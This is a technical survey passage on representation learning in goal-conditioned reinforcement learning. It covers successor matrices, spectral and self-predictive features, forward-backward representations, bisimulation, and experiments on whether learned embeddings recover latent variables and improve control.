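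Another test is more informative about geometry. In a small maze, the researchers replaced the goal with the midpoint of a shortest path to it and compared the policy's actions for the two targets. The average cosine between the actions was 0.79, compared with −0.07 when the replacement was at the same distance but off the path. The policy therefore mostly acted as if the midpoint lay in the same direction as the goal, as it would if routes were straight lines in the embedding.

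The embedding distances also had a rank correlation of 0.76 with shortest-path lengths in a U-shaped maze, compared with 0.47 for standard contrastive learning. This better ordering of distances was not enough to improve control in the maze, where average success during training was almost identical, at 84.7% and 84.6%.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, explains why a direction might be enough. In continuous time with predictable dynamics, the best action minimises its immediate cost plus the rate at which it changes the remaining cost to the goal. The goal affects this calculation only through the gradient of the remaining cost, which describes how that cost changes as the state changes.

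They also prove that if a waypoint lies close to an optimal route, the gradients towards it and towards the goal have nearly the same direction, provided the learned distance is accurate. For a waypoint exactly on the route, the unit vectors in these two directions differ by at most $8\sqrt{2L\delta}/m$, where $\delta$ is the largest error in the learned distance, $L$ limits how fast its gradient changes, and $m$ is the smallest allowed length of the true gradient. With $L=m=1$ and an error of only 0.01, the bound still permits an angle of 69 degrees, so it is too weak to explain the agreement in the midpoint test.

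The rule for choosing waypoints worked less well than the directions. When Swaminathan and colleagues drew random sets of candidates in a U-shaped maze, 78% of the sets contained a state on a shortest path to the goal. The rule picked such a state in only 13% to 19% of draws, compared with 8% for a random choice. One likely reason is that the inner product compares each candidate with the goal but does not use the agent's position, whereas both interpolation formulas also use the start. In two small mazes, the researchers replaced the candidate pool with a model trained to generate midpoints of trajectories from the current position and the goal. Average success during training rose from 46% to 61% in one maze and from 27% to 52% in the other.

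## Value functions learned from rewards

In most reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict value directly from rewards, without contrastive pairs. Its last layer is usually linear, so the value of a state $x$ is $V(x)=\phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation and $w$ is a vector of weights.

A single reward puts very little structure into $\phi$. Suppose a corridor has a goal in the middle and a room at each end, ten steps from the goal. If the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma=0.9$, both rooms have a value of $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. Their vectors must have the same component along $w$, but the loss doesn't restrict the other directions, so the two rooms may share one vector. Contrastive training on neighbouring states would favour different vectors, because the rooms are 20 steps apart.

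*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which the representation is the value itself, $\phi(x)=V(x)$, and $w=1$. The error is zero, but one number per state is useless for almost anything else. For example, if the goal moves into the left room, no new choice of $w$ can give the two rooms different values.

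### One reward and many policies

An agent that improves its policy has to represent a sequence of value functions, even for one reward. If a policy walks to the goal from the left room but never leaves the right room, the left room has a value of 0.35 and the right room has a value of 0. A representation that works for both this policy and the original one must separate the two rooms.

Bellemare and colleagues therefore look for the $d$ features that minimize the worst linear approximation error over all policies. The squared error is a convex function of the value function, so it is largest at a corner of the convex hull of all value functions. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy that raises the value of some states and lowers the value of others. With $n$ states there are at most $2^n$ such value functions, and finding even one of them for a given weighting of the states is NP-hard.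 The paper then minimizes an average error instead of the worst case, and this problem has a simple solution.

### The successor matrix

The average is easiest to study with one policy and many rewards. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $r$ the vector of rewards. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $V=r+\gamma PV$, and therefore

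$$V=Mr,\qquad M=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}=I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\cdots.$$

The entry $M(x,y)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $y$ starting from $x$. Peter Dayan introduced this matrix to reinforcement learning in 1993 as the successor representation. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) notes that the theory of Markov chains already had it under another name. Multiplying $M$ by $1-\gamma$ gives the discounted occupancy measure, so each column of $M$ is a goal-conditioned value function up to a constant. For the chain from A to B to C with $\gamma=0.5$, $M$ is the earlier table of occupancy measures multiplied by 2. If the only reward is 1 at B, the values of A, B and C are the entries of the second column, 0.5, 1 and 0.

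If a network has to predict the value for every possible reward by changing only $w$, every column of $M$ must be a linear function of $\phi$. But $M$ is invertible, so $n$ states need $n$ features. With fewer features, the network can represent some value functions only approximately.

Theorem 3 of Bellemare and colleagues describes the best approximation. Suppose the value functions come from some distribution, and the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for the $d$ features. The average squared error is

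$$\mathbb E\|V\|^2-\mathrm{tr}\big(U^\top\,\mathbb E[VV^\top]\,U\big),$$

so the best features are the $d$ eigenvectors of $\mathbb E[VV^\top]$ with the largest eigenvalues, the principal components of the value functions. If each task rewards a single state and all states are equally likely, $\mathbb E[VV^\top]$ is proportional to $MM^\top$, and its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of $M$. For an agent that moves at random, these are essentially the proto-value functions that Sridhar Mahadevan and Mauro Maggioni had proposed as smooth features of a state space.

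### The link to the positive-pair graph

Suppose $P$ is symmetric, so that every step is as likely as its reverse. If positive pairs are consecutive states and every state is equally common, $P$ is also the normalised adjacency matrix of the positive-pair graph. Write $\lambda$ for its eigenvalues. If $Pv=\lambda v$, then $(I-\gamma P)v=(1-\gamma\lambda)v$, and so

$$Mv=\frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,v.$$

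The successor matrix has the same eigenvectors as the graph, in the same order. We can illustrate this by treating the four views of two animals as states of a Markov chain, with the entries of their normalised adjacency matrix (0.48, 0.36 and 0.08) as transition probabilities.

| Eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue of $P$ | Eigenvalue of $M$ at $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 10 |
| dogs from cats | 0.68 | 2.58 |
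| one dog view from the other | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| one cat view from the other | 0.12 | 1.12 |

If the rewards of the four states are independent with equal variance, the direction that separates dogs from cats accounts for 73% of the variance in value that remains after removing the constant function. The best two features are therefore the constant and the difference between dogs and cats. Minimizing the spectral contrastive loss gave the same two features, up to the scale of the coordinates.

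With a reward of 1 at the first dog view, the true values are 3.70 there, 2.58 at the second dog view and 1.86 at each cat view. Estimates based on two features are 3.14 at both dog views and 1.86 at each cat view, so an agent using them could favor dogs over cats but could not distinguish the rewarded dog view from the other.

This structure appears only when value includes future rewards. At $\gamma=0$, value equals reward and every eigenvalue of $M$ is 1, so no direction matters more than another. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the eigenvalue for the distinction between dogs and cats rises to 2.75 times that of the finer distinctions.

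### When transitions have a direction

The shared eigenvectors are much less useful when $P$ is not symmetric. In the chain from A to B to C, $P$ has only two independent eigenvectors, $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,0,0)$. Both have equal entries for B and C, so no combination of them equals the value function $(0.5,1,0)$ for a reward at B.

Loops cause a different problem. In a one-way loop through three states, $P$ has the eigenvalue 1 and a pair of complex eigenvalues. If a representation has two real features and one is the constant, only one is left for the complex pair, which needs two. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this as a case where temporal-difference learning may have no suitable set of features to converge to.

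Bellemare and colleagues' theorem still holds, because $MM^\top$ is symmetric for any $P$. The best features are still the left singular vectors of $M$, but these may differ from both the eigenvectors and the singular vectors of $P$. The theory of optimal features therefore extends to directed transitions more easily than the analogy with an undirected graph does.

### What temporal-difference learning adds

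Even a network trained on a single reward may learn more structure than its loss requires. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, study this by following the values during training. In continuous time, temporal-difference learning changes a table of values $V_t$ according to

$$\frac{dV_t}{dt}=r+\gamma PV_t-V_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_t-V=e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}(V_0-V).$$

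The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. In the four-view chain at $\gamma=0.9$ and $t=5$, 61% of the constant part remains, along with 14% of the part that separates dogs from cats and 1.2% of each part that separates views of one animal. The remaining error therefore reflects the structure of the environment, even if every reward is zero. Monte Carlo learning, which trains on complete observed returns, shrinks all parts at the same rate and so does not give the error this structure.

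For representations, Lyle and Rowland let many linear outputs share the features $\Phi$, a matrix with one row per state. Each output predicts the same value function with its own random weights, which stay fixed. With unlimited outputs and a suitably scaled learning rate, the reward terms average out and

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-(I-\gamma P)\Phi.$$

If $P$ has distinct real eigenvalues, the space spanned by $K$ features approaches the space spanned by the $K$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The paper orders the eigenvalues by absolute value, but the decay rates depend on sign, so a direction with $\lambda=-0.8$ vanishes faster than one with $\lambda=0.3$. The features themselves also shrink to zero, which is a risk for agents that rarely see a reward.

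Predicting the values of many random rewards avoids this. The features then converge to $MZ$, where $Z$ is a random Gaussian matrix. If the random rewards are independent with equal variance, each feature has covariance $MM^\top$, the matrix from Bellemare and colleagues' theorem. On Atari, an agent trained with this extra task generally did well in games where rewards were rare, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, though it was unstable in *Seaquest*.

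The fixed weights are an important assumption. Lyle and Rowland trained the weights too, in a small grid of four rooms. A feature first resembled a smooth eigenvector but later converged to one that is not smooth, the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue.

### Networks that predict their own representations

Self-predictive methods train a network to predict its own representation of the next state, without using the reward. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) used this as an additional loss, with moving-average targets like those of many JEPAs. Because these methods use no negatives, theorists had to explain why training doesn't collapse.

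*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why features stay distinct when the predictor is linear. The analysis assumes that the predictor is always the best one for the current features, and that no gradient flows through the target. The best predictor's errors are uncorrelated with the features, which are its inputs. The encoder's update is a combination of these errors, so $\Phi^\top\,d\Phi/dt=0$. Therefore $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes, and features that start out different cannot become the same.

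With symmetric transitions, equally common states and orthonormal initial features, they also prove that training never lowers

$$f(\Phi)=\big\|\Phi^\top P\,\Phi\big\|^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. If the features are eigenvectors, $f$ is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. In the four-view chain, the constant and the dog-cat direction score $1+0.68^2=1.46$, while the constant and a difference between two dog views score 1.01. The maximum always belongs to the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, so a direction with $\lambda=-0.8$ now beats one with $\lambda=0.3$, unlike in temporal-difference learning.

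Training may not reach this maximum. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states, where the agent switches state with probability 0.9 and the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. A single feature that starts near the second eigenvector must converge to it. They write that the feature ends at a point that is not an eigenvector, but $f=0$ at every such point, and training can't lower $f$. Either way, the feature misses the top eigenvector. That helps in this example, because the top eigenvector is constant, while the second has different values in the two states.

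Without symmetry, $f$ can fall. On 100 random environments it usually still rose a lot, but Tang and colleagues constructed one in which a single representation barely improved:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

States 1 and 2 lead to the same futures, so features for predicting the future can merge them. The agent reaches states 2 and 3 from the same places with the same probabilities, so features that describe a destination can merge those two. A single representation that merges both pairs must merge all three states.

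Tang and colleagues therefore train two representations, one that predicts forwards and one that predicts backwards. They prove that this training never lowers the corresponding objective for singular vectors, and the objective improved steadily in the example. The proof assumes that every column of $P$ sums to 1. The chain from A to B to C violates this assumption, as does any environment in which the agent moves to a goal and stays there.

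### Forward-backward representations

The successor matrix describes one policy, but each reward has its own best policy. Touati and Ollivier handle this by learning a family of policies $\pi_z$, where $z$ is a vector that encodes the reward. They look for functions $F$ and $B$ such that, for every $z$,

$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')=\frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')}{\rho(s',a')},\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

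where $\rho$ is the distribution of states and actions in the data. Apart from a factor of $1-\gamma$, the left equation makes the inner product a density ratio, whose logarithm a contrastive critic would learn.

Given a reward $r$, the agent sets $z=\mathbb E_\rho[r(s,a)B(s,a)]$. Multiplying the first equation by $\rho r$ and summing over all $(s',a')$ shows that the value of $\pi_z$ is $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action that maximises this value. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own value function is optimal, so $\pi_z$ is optimal without further training.

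The agent can also combine goals. It adds two goals' $B$ vectors to reach the nearer one, and subtracts a state's $B$ vector to avoid that state. Value functions can't be combined by adding and subtracting them, so $F$ has to depend on $z$.

All this requires an exact factorisation. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact factorisation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, because every successor matrix is invertible. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is partly because the error scales with the reward. A more serious problem is that some nonzero rewards are encoded as zero. In the four-view chain, a representation that merges the two dog views does this to a reward of +1 at one and −1 at the other.

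Touati and Ollivier saw a milder version in a maze. With 25 dimensions, the values were blurred and the agent often stopped right next to its goal. They also prove that if the average error in the density ratio is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, the policy's value is within $3\varepsilon\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum, where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For non-negative rewards, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3, while the density ratio averages 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

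Training is also difficult because $F$ determines the policies and the policies determine what $F$ should be. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual convergence proof fails for this reason, though training could still converge. In a test with three states and three actions, the density ratio still had an error of 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. When they fixed the policy to the one in the data, all the errors they measured fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps.

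The fixed-policy version takes only one step of policy improvement from the data-collecting policy, but it scored higher than the original on eight of ten benchmark domains, though some of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On a task with a single cube, it succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 30% for Hilbert representations, which learn a distance. *TD-JEPA* (2025) combines self-prediction with the same kind of policy family, and its optimality result covers only rewards that are linear functions of the learned features.

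### Bisimulation

Bisimulation uses rewards to define a different geometry, in which two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. For a fixed policy, the distance satisfies

$$d(x,y)=|r(x)-r(y)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid x),P(\cdot\mid y)\big),$$

where $W_d$ is the smallest average distance we can get by matching the possible next states of $x$ with those of $y$. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) traces the idea to work by Larsen and Skou in 1989.

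If the two rooms at the ends of the corridor are mirror images and the agent behaves the same way in both, we can match every state in one with its mirror image in the other, and the distance between the rooms is zero. Matching states still have different rows in the successor matrix, because the agent visits different states from each room.

The difference in value between two states is never larger than their bisimulation distance, but the distance can be large even when the values are equal. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately, another gives a reward of 1 after one step, and neither gives any other reward. Both states have a value of 0.9, but the distance between them is $0.9+0.9\times1=1.8$.

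*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trained an encoder so that distances between embeddings match this metric, to discard details irrelevant to control. The approach depends on informative rewards, because if every reward is the same, all distances are zero and the best encoder gives every input the same embedding. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) discusses tasks with rare or nearly constant rewards, and the 2024 paper on invariance bases its metric on what the agent can control.

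### Value from videos

*VIP* (2022), short for value-implicit pre-training, learns a value function from videos of people, which contain neither rewards nor robot actions. It treats a later frame as the goal, so that the distance between the embeddings of a frame and the goal can serve as a reward for a robot. The method comes from reinforcement learning, but its loss is an implicit form of contrastive learning over time, which also makes embeddings change smoothly between frames. The paper reports that a robot could learn real tasks from a handful of trajectories.

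### How accurate are the learned occupancy measures?

Many of these methods approximate the same occupancy measure. According to *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), its self-predictive loss, BYOL-$\gamma$, also captures information related to this measure. *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (Venugopal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how good the approximations are in a large maze with varied data. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true log densities of the goal across actions, and the success rate of an agent that chose the best of 16 sampled actions.

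| Method | Nearby goals | Distant goals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0% |
| TD-JEPA | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0% |
| BYOL-$\gamma$ | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Contrastive learning | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Temporal metric distillation | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0% |
| GTSE, one inner product | 0.60 | 0.52 | 25% |
| GTSE | 0.63 | 0.55 | 38% |

Their own method, GTSE, uses an idea from generative models. It mixes future states with varying amounts of noise, from pure noise, whose density is known, to no noise at all. A network learns how fast the log density of a goal changes as the noise decreases. Adding up these changes, starting from the log density under pure noise, gives the goal's log density under the occupancy measure.

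Venugopal and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to rank. A sum of inner products of $\delta$-dimensional vectors, one for each noise level, can have a rank far above $\delta$. But the version with a separate inner product at each level and the version whose final score is one ordinary inner product both had a 25% success rate. Training across noise levels therefore seems to matter more in this maze than the extra rank.

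Across seven OGBench data sets, GTSE averaged 37.9% success and the single-inner-product version averaged 31.6%. TD-JEPA, the best of the earlier methods, averaged 18.6%. In the four-legged robot's maze, however, plain contrastive learning beat the full GTSE, 73% to 53%.

They also froze each method's features and trained a new value function on them for five tasks with rewards. The single-inner-product version averaged 62%, compared with 58% for a network trained from scratch on the rewards, and its advantage came entirely from one task. Contrastive features averaged 24%, and forward-backward features averaged 15%. In theory, the occupancy measure determines the value for every reward, but these two frozen approximations of it made learning from rewards harder.

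## Whether the guarantees hold for data from a goal-directed agent

The theorems about clusters, manifolds and latent variables make assumptions about how pairs are generated. A goal-seeking agent generates its pairs by acting, so its policy affects whether those assumptions hold. The critic-value identity assumes less about the data. It requires positives with the right distribution of delays, negatives from the overall distribution of future states, and an optimal critic.

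### The premises one by one

| Premise | Which results use it | Trajectories of a goal-seeking agent | Critic-value identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing rule is fixed | All | True of a fixed data set, false while the agent is still learning | Applies to each data set separately |
| Pairs are equally likely in either order | Positive-pair graph | Usually false, because the agent moves towards goals | Not needed |
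| Both members have the same distribution | Recovery of latent variables | Usually false, because later states are closer to goals | Not needed |
| A partner can fall anywhere (full support) | Recovery with InfoNCE | False if some moves are irreversible or something stays fixed during an episode | Not needed, but untried actions get no value |
| Latent variables are independent | Recovery with LeJEPA | Usually false, because a policy coordinates its movements | Not needed |
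| Training reaches the optimum | All | Uncertain, and the optimum moves as the policy changes | Needed |

The chain from A to B to C violates three of these premises. If each state is equally common as an anchor and $\gamma=0.5$, A makes up a third of the anchors but only a sixth of the partners. The pair (A, C) occurs, but (C, A) never does. Full support fails because an agent in C can't return to A or B.

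We could remove the order and the unequal distributions by using every pair in both directions. A shared encoder trained to bring partners together already does this, because $\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2$ is the same in either order. The theory of the positive-pair graph then applies to the symmetrised pairs, but the graph's eigenvectors do not encode which way the agent can travel, which a value function needs.

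Consecutive states also make the optimum harder to reach. They are nearly identical, so the correlation $\rho$ between partners is close to 1. LeJEPA's approximate recovery theorem bounds the nonlinear variance by the excess loss divided by $2\rho(1-\rho)$. This divisor is 0.095 at $\rho=0.95$ but only 0.002 at $\rho=0.999$, so the same excess loss allows almost 50 times as much nonlinear variance.

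### The Reacher experiment

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* compares Gaussian pairs with trajectories on the same simulated robot arm, Reacher. The arm has a shoulder that turns freely and a wrist that bends up to 2.79 radians either way. The two joint angles are the latent variables, and the encoder takes images of 64 by 64 pixels as input.

For the Gaussian pairs, Klindt and colleagues drew joint angles from the model in their theorem, where each angle has correlation $\rho$ with its value in the other member of the pair. For the trajectory pairs, they took moments a fixed number of steps apart from 10,000 episodes of a trained policy. Both conditions used 100,000 pairs and the same network. They also put the arm's target in the same place in every image. In ordinary recordings, the target's position could vary between episodes but stay fixed within each one, which would violate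 full support.

They measured recovery in two directions:

- $R^2(h\to z)$ is the share of the joint angles' variance that a linear function of the embedding explains. This is what a linear probe measures.
- $R^2(z\to h)$ is the share of the embedding's variance that a linear function of the joint angles explains. It is low if the embedding also contains nonlinear functions of the angles.

The two $R^2$ values can differ a lot. On the two-dimensional spiral data, an encoder with 16 outputs had $R^2(h\to z)=0.998$ but $R^2(z\to h)=0.651$, because its extra outputs were nonlinear functions of the latent variables.

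The two measures agreed on Gaussian pairs from the arm. Both rose from 0.67 at $\rho=0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho=0.9$, and were still 0.95 at $\rho=0.99$. The table gives the results for trajectories.

| Steps apart | Shoulder correlation | Wrist correlation | $R^2(z\to h)$ | $R^2(h\to z)$, shoulder | $R^2(h\to z)$, wrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
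| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The paper reports that total $R^2(z\to h)$ never exceeds 0.5 on trajectories. A linear probe did better, recovering the two joints with an average $R^2$ of 0.79 at eight steps apart, but this is still well below 0.95.

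Negative values mean that the linear fit did worse than always predicting the average. This can happen because the fit and the test used different images. In both conditions, the test images showed joint angles drawn from a Gaussian, so the trajectory encoders were apparently tested on a different mix of arm positions from the one they had trained on. This mismatch may explain some of the gap.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the remaining gap, because the trajectories violate several premises at once, as the paper acknowledges. The wrist's angles are far from Gaussian (the paper calls them nearly uniform in one passage and nearly bimodal in another). The two joints change at different rates. In 13.6% of cases, the shoulder is more than half a turn from its zero position. The image then looks the same as it would for a smaller angle, so no encoder could recover the recorded angle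 from it.

The non-Gaussian shape alone need not reduce linear recovery much, since recovery is still nearly complete for an evenly spread variable. Unequal rates of change could reduce it more. With Gaussian variables, a two-output encoder drops the faster variable if its correlation is below the square of the slower one's. At four steps apart, the wrist's correlation is 0.991 and the shoulder's squared correlation is 0.994, so the encoder should represent the shoulder twice and omit the wrist. At 32 steps, the wrist's correlation is 0.928 and the shoulder's squared correlation is 0.920, so the encoder should keep both. The wrist's scores roughly follow this rule, except at eight steps, where the encoder recovered the wrist although the rule narrowly predicts that it would not. Training on Gaussian angles with the policy's unequal correlations would test this explanation.

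Klindt and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the angles change between partners. Over one or two steps, the angles hardly change, so aligning partners provides little information. Over 64 steps, the wrist's changes reflect the two positions that the policy tends to put it in. Over 8 and 16 steps, the changes are informative and also close to Gaussian.

The trajectory encoder also gave longer paths in the planning test described earlier, where length was measured in joint angles and divided by the straight-line distance between the path's ends. Across all the encoders, this ratio fell as $R^2$ rose.

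The paper recommends collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk with equal spread in every direction. A policy that is good at reaching goals does not explore this way, because it spends most of its time in a small part of the state space.

### An agent that pursues one goal

While an agent is learning, its representation also affects the data it collects. The critic's scores shape the policy, and the policy produces the trajectories that supply the next training pairs.

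Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, tested an extreme version of this loop. Their contrastive agent pursued the same difficult goal in every episode, without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. It first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block to another bin, 15,895 at inserting a peg into a hole, and 11,724 at getting through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each of the three robot-arm tasks or 400,000 episodes of the maze.

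It did better than the same algorithm with a human-designed range of easy and hard goals. The agent learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and finally to pick them up, all before it ever reached the goal. Once it succeeded regularly, it explored less.

The critic-value identity can't explain this exploration. The goal appears in neither the positives nor the negatives until the agent reaches it, so its density ratio is 0/0 and the loss does not determine its score. Liu and colleagues wrote that they lacked a theoretical explanation, but one experiment suggested that using an inner product of vectors matters. When they replaced it with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together, pursuing one goal worked worse than pursuing many.

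Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, propose an explanation. They assume that the embedding of a state and action equals the average embedding of its future states $s_f$. The score for the goal is then

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)=\mathbb E\big[\psi(s_f)^\top\psi(g)\big]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\big].$$

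Up to the factor $1-\gamma$, the right side is a value function whose reward is the similarity between the current state's embedding and the goal's. The agent therefore seeks states whose embeddings are similar to the goal's, even if it has never seen the goal. If embeddings have length 1, the assumption holds exactly only if all the future states have the same embedding, because the average of different unit vectors has length less than 1.

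Training then lowers this similarity for states the agent has visited without finding the goal. At the start, all embeddings, including the goal's, are close together. Suppose two states have the embeddings $(0.9,\pm0.44)$, where the first coordinate points towards the goal. Each has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.62 with the other, so the critic barely distinguishes them. If the embeddings move to $(0,\pm1)$, the inner products become 1 and −1. Removing the shared component therefore lowers the contrastive loss, but it also removes the similarity to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the embeddings can settle at right angles to the goal's, assuming that the goal's embedding stays fixed, the batch is large and the states' embeddings start with independent random differences.

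The agent then tends to go to places it has not yet ruled out. When it finds the goal, the goal becomes a positive partner for the states on the way there, and their similarity to the goal rises. The paper reports this rise in experiments but does not prove that it must happen.

To test whether neural networks were necessary, the researchers gave each state of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle its own vector in a table. States that the agent visited often became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar afterwards, so a neural network was not required. The shared vectors did matter, because the agent needed about 100 times as much data when the researchers stored the similarities directly, without vectors.

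Interventions on the embedding changed the agent's behaviour as the theory predicts. In a four-room maze, the researchers gave a patch of one room the same embedding as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and made detours to the patch even on trips that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's embedding, the agent avoided that room and found other routes.

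The proof relies on embeddings of length 1, but Liu and colleagues did not fix the length of theirs in the original experiments.

Under this explanation, the states represented as similar to the goal are mostly places the agent has not yet searched until it first succeeds, and afterwards they lie along a route that worked. Two agents in the same maze could therefore learn different embeddings if they searched it in different orders. The embeddings also depend on the data-collection rule. When the agent in the four-room maze pursued goals drawn uniformly at random, the states it visited often stayed similar to the target goal, and it explored poorly.

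### Do better goal representations improve control?

Many methods try to make a goal's embedding reflect how long the goal takes to reach. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether capturing this time more accurately helps an agent act (*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026). They used the dual representation, which describes a goal by its temporal distances from other states. In mazes, they computed these distances exactly by searching the map and gave them to the policy in place of learned ones.

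In nine comparisons on fixed data, exact distances made no clear difference in six, raised success by 19.5 and 6.4 percentage points in two, and lowered it by 8.2 points in one. The table gives success rates in percent for a four-legged robot in a large maze. The algorithm, GCIVL, learns a value function and then imitates the recorded actions that it rates highly.

| Description of the goal | Added to the robot's state | Success |
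|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | nothing | 15.7 |
| Learned distances | nothing | 32.2 |
| Exact distances | nothing | 30.0 |
| Random numbers for each maze cell | nothing | 31.9 |
| Raw goal | position features | 71.0 |
| Learned distances | position features | 83.9 |

The random numbers identify the goal's cell but contain no information about distance, yet they worked as well as exact distances. In another test, the researchers added noise until the representation ranked distant goals in roughly the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.41. Success fell by 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 points with contrastive learning, but neither drop was statistically clear.

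Describing the robot's own position mattered much more. Success was 39.6 points higher when the policy received the random numbers for the robot's cell instead of the goal's. The position features in the table are 256 sines and cosines computed from the robot's coordinates, without a map. They make nearby positions easier for the network to distinguish. Sakib and colleagues ruled out network size as the cause of the gain but did not establish the exact mechanism.

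These results weaken the inference that a more accurate goal embedding leads to a better policy, but they don't show that temporal distances are useless for control. The experiment changed how the policy receives the goal, while the algorithm still learned its own values. The exact distances were between maze cells, so they ignored the robot's posture and speed. The tests covered navigation from coordinates, and the gains from position features did not carry over to manipulation tasks.

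### Value estimates in a robot foundation model

Zhang and colleagues, who built the robot model PRTS, apply the critic-value identity to written instructions. One of the two directions of their loss trains the model to pick the right instruction for a state and action. The right instruction is the same at every moment of a demonstration, so this direction mainly teaches the model to tell tasks apart.

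The weight $\gamma^{T-t}$, for a moment with $T-t$ steps left, enters in the other direction, where the model picks states and actions for an instruction $l$. If the state and action determine how many steps remain, the best score within a task is the logarithm of this weight plus a constant for the instruction:

$$\psi(l)^\top\phi(s,a)=-(T-t)\log(1/\gamma)+c(l).$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a state 100 steps before the end of a demonstration scores 1.0 lower than the final state.

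The paper reports state-of-the-art success on several simulated benchmarks and on 14 real-world tasks. Success rates are only indirect evidence that the value estimates are accurate, because learning to tell instructions apart could also improve the policy. A direct test would start the robot in many different states and compare the model's scores with how often and how quickly the robot completes the instruction.

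### Positions on how far the theory extends

Researchers can accept all of these results and still disagree about whether the theory of contrastive representations extends to value functions.

On one view, the theory extends to data from a goal-directed agent through the critic-value identity. The same derivation gives the optimal critic for crops of photographs and for states on a trajectory, and it doesn't require symmetric pairs or Gaussian variables. Zhang et al. and Eysenbach et al. build their methods on this identity. But the identity determines only the critic's scores. It doesn't determine how the vectors are arranged or the value of a goal that is missing from the data.

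Others would say that the extension requires a quasimetric, a directed distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the successor distance, so that an agent can represent irreversible moves and combine trajectories. But separate encoders for states and goals can represent direction without defining a quasimetric, and agents with symmetric distances have done well in mazes. Most moves in a maze are reversible, so tasks with many irreversible steps would test this view better.

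A third position is that the theory extends to reachability but not to the recovery of latent variables. The Reacher results fit this view, and so does the earlier example of a wall across the table, where an encoder whose distances match travel times can't be a rotation of the ball's coordinates.

Klindt and colleagues are more optimistic about recovery. They suggest that an agent's actions could supply information that the Gaussian assumption now provides. For example, a model could avoid collapse by learning to infer which action led from one state to the next, without forcing its embeddings to be Gaussian. They think this is a promising way to recover non-Gaussian variables that an agent controls, but they have not proved it.
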